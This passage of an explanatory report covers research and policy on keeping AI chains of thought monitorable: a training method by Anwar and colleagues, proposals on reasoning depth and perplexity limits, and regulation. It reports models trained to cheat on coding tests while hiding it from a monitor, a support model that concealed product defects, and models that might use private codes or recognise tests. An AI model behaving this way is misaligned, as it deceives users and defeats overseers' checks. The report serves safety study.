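Suppose the rounding agent writes one chain in which it considers changing the test and another in which it considers repairing the function. If a one-token output meaning "edit the test" has a probability of 0.8 after the first chain and 0.2 after the second, the average is 0.5 and the first chain's reward is ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47. If the output were equally likely after both chains, the reward would be zero, because an observer would learn nothing from the chain about what the agent was going to do.

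The training caps the reward for chains that are already informative, so it concentrates on the less informative ones. A second term limits how far the model can change which outputs follow a given chain. Without this limit, the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code where, for example, "check the rounding" means "edit the test". The method uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

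Anwar and colleagues tested it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative.

- They trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains, which lowered its monitorability on a set of science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On AIME mathematics problems, it recovered only 24%.
- A small coding model had learned to cheat on tests and hide it from a monitor. Its cheating fell from 86.3% of solutions to 26.6%, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. False alarms rose slightly, from 2.9% to 3.9%.
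- A customer-support model had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects. It denied a defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations before the training and 24.5% afterwards. The monitor's catch rate for these denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

For the coding model, multiplying the averages suggests that undetected cheating fell from about 85 to 17 solutions in every 100. Most of the drop came from less cheating, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Training without the second term raised the share of cheating the monitor caught to 54.5%, but the monitor then wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest solutions.

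The method also helped undamaged models. On three sets of harmful requests, both text monitors and a probe became better at predicting whether a response would be unsafe. On one set, the probe's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 71.4% to 80.2%. Training the text can therefore also make the hidden states easier to read, so a developer doesn't have to choose between readable text and readable hidden states.

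This weakens the claim that erosion is inevitable. However, Anwar and colleagues used controlled examples, and they leave open whether the gains would extend to natural failures in stronger agents or survive later training. Their reward also measures how well a chain predicts an output, not whether it reveals the motive. "I'll change the expected value to 10.12" predicts the edit perfectly, whether the agent is mistaken or means to fool the developer. The method also needs a written chain, so it doesn't work for a model that reasons only in vectors.

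*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) had similar results. It compared three training methods, one of which rewards the model according to a monitor's judgement, and found that each could improve monitorability. Its two measures sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task, so a developer could pick the more flattering measure. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains that training on any stand-in for good behaviour can produce good behaviour, but also partly rewards misbehaviour that the stand-in doesn't detect. Its author tentatively favours using such signals more. A developer who did so would need to keep some monitors out of training to check the result.

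### Five proposals

The proposals differ mainly in when they take effect and how much they leave to the developer.

| Proposal | Who supports it | What it could catch | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider monitorability in design decisions | Korbak and colleagues | A loss that the developer had overlooked | The developer considers it and goes ahead |
| Disclose depth | Sheffield and colleagues, Redwood Research | A sudden increase, even before training | Depth is a poor guide to useful reasoning |
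| Limit depth | OpenAI researchers describe a voluntary, unpublished limit on looping | Growth in long unwritten plans | Short deceptions and wide networks of agents pass |
| Test monitorability before scaling | OpenAI | A measured decline, whatever its cause | The model recognises the tests, or the pass mark is too low |
| Take no step towards latent reasoning | Closest to Kokotajlo's reaction to Astra | Small steps that would add up | It blocks readable designs, and outsiders can't see violations |

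Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, quotes Korbak and colleagues' advice that developers "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT monitorability". He reads this as a gentle way of saying that giving up the safeguard would be highly dangerous. But the quoted advice sets no limit on how much monitorability developers may give up. OpenAI's researchers say they limited Astra's looping to keep its reasoning legible, so the company can claim it followed the advice while its critics believe it did what the advice was meant to prevent.

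Disclosing depth would at least give both sides the same facts. The comparison that Sheffield and colleagues suggest should include the model's immediate predecessor, which Pachocki's figure for Astra left out. A depth figure doesn't measure how a model uses that depth, so it is best used to trigger further tests.

A fixed limit on depth would be easier to enforce, but nobody knows at what depth dangerous unwritten planning begins. If regulators set the limit at twice the depth of a 2026 model, models without any loops would reach it within about four years through ordinary growth. Regulators would then have to stop models from getting deeper or raise the limit. A limit on the longest path would also fail to cover thousands of agents exchanging hidden states in parallel.

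Testing monitorability before scaling targets the problem more directly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Other developers could use many of the same tests, because Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of their datasets and their scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). But a test needs a trained model, and by the time a large model fails, its developer has paid for it and has a strong reason to accept it anyway. Testing a smaller version first would reduce this pressure, but the loss of monitorability might appear only at full size.

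The norm against any step is the simplest and avoids arguments about how many loops are too many, but it would still need a definition of "step". If adding layers counts, the norm forbids what has been normal progress in machine learning for decades, and if it doesn't, a developer can add layers to get much of the same depth.

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a shared standard that would depend on monitorability without restricting architecture. Pachocki argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare how advanced their models are, and should agree not to go beyond certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that his example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought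 monitors.

The timing matters to him because he expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he thinks AI-driven research could bring rapid advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", faster than monitoring could improve. A week after his post, Altman and Brockman proposed that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on monitorability.

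This would address the finding that better text prediction makes models harder to monitor, which a rule about loops would not. But two models can have the same perplexity and very different depths, so one might write out a plan that the other could complete in its hidden states. Altman and Brockman also want the standards to accommodate different technical approaches, so a latent design could pass if its developer met the monitorability criteria. Their proposal therefore resembles the burden of proof more than a ban.

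Whether Pachocki's proposal works could depend on details he left out. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders can't check OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from its private code. If developers themselves define a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, a weak probe might be enough to let them continue.

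### Promises and laws

Diario TI compares OpenAI's plan, an agreement between companies, with a law that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on the same day. Under his proposal, public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or deployment. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. That delay would give assessors time to examine a new architecture before developers used it to design the next one. At the end of November, both were still proposals.

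Existing law gives regulators some way to ask about unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses severe risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. The assessments cover released models and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. A model's ability to plan without writing is relevant to the risk of circumvention, but a duty to assess that risk doesn't limit the model's depth.

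OpenAI tries not to grade chains of thought, measures monitorability and has introduced safety cases, but none of these commits it to keeping depth below a stated level. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. That body could define a common way to report depth.

Such a report can be checked without publishing the design. OpenAI's new outside assessors can receive source code, model checkpoints and technical documentation, depending on their task. With access to the architecture, they could run a program like the one by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and publish only how the result compares with the previous model's.
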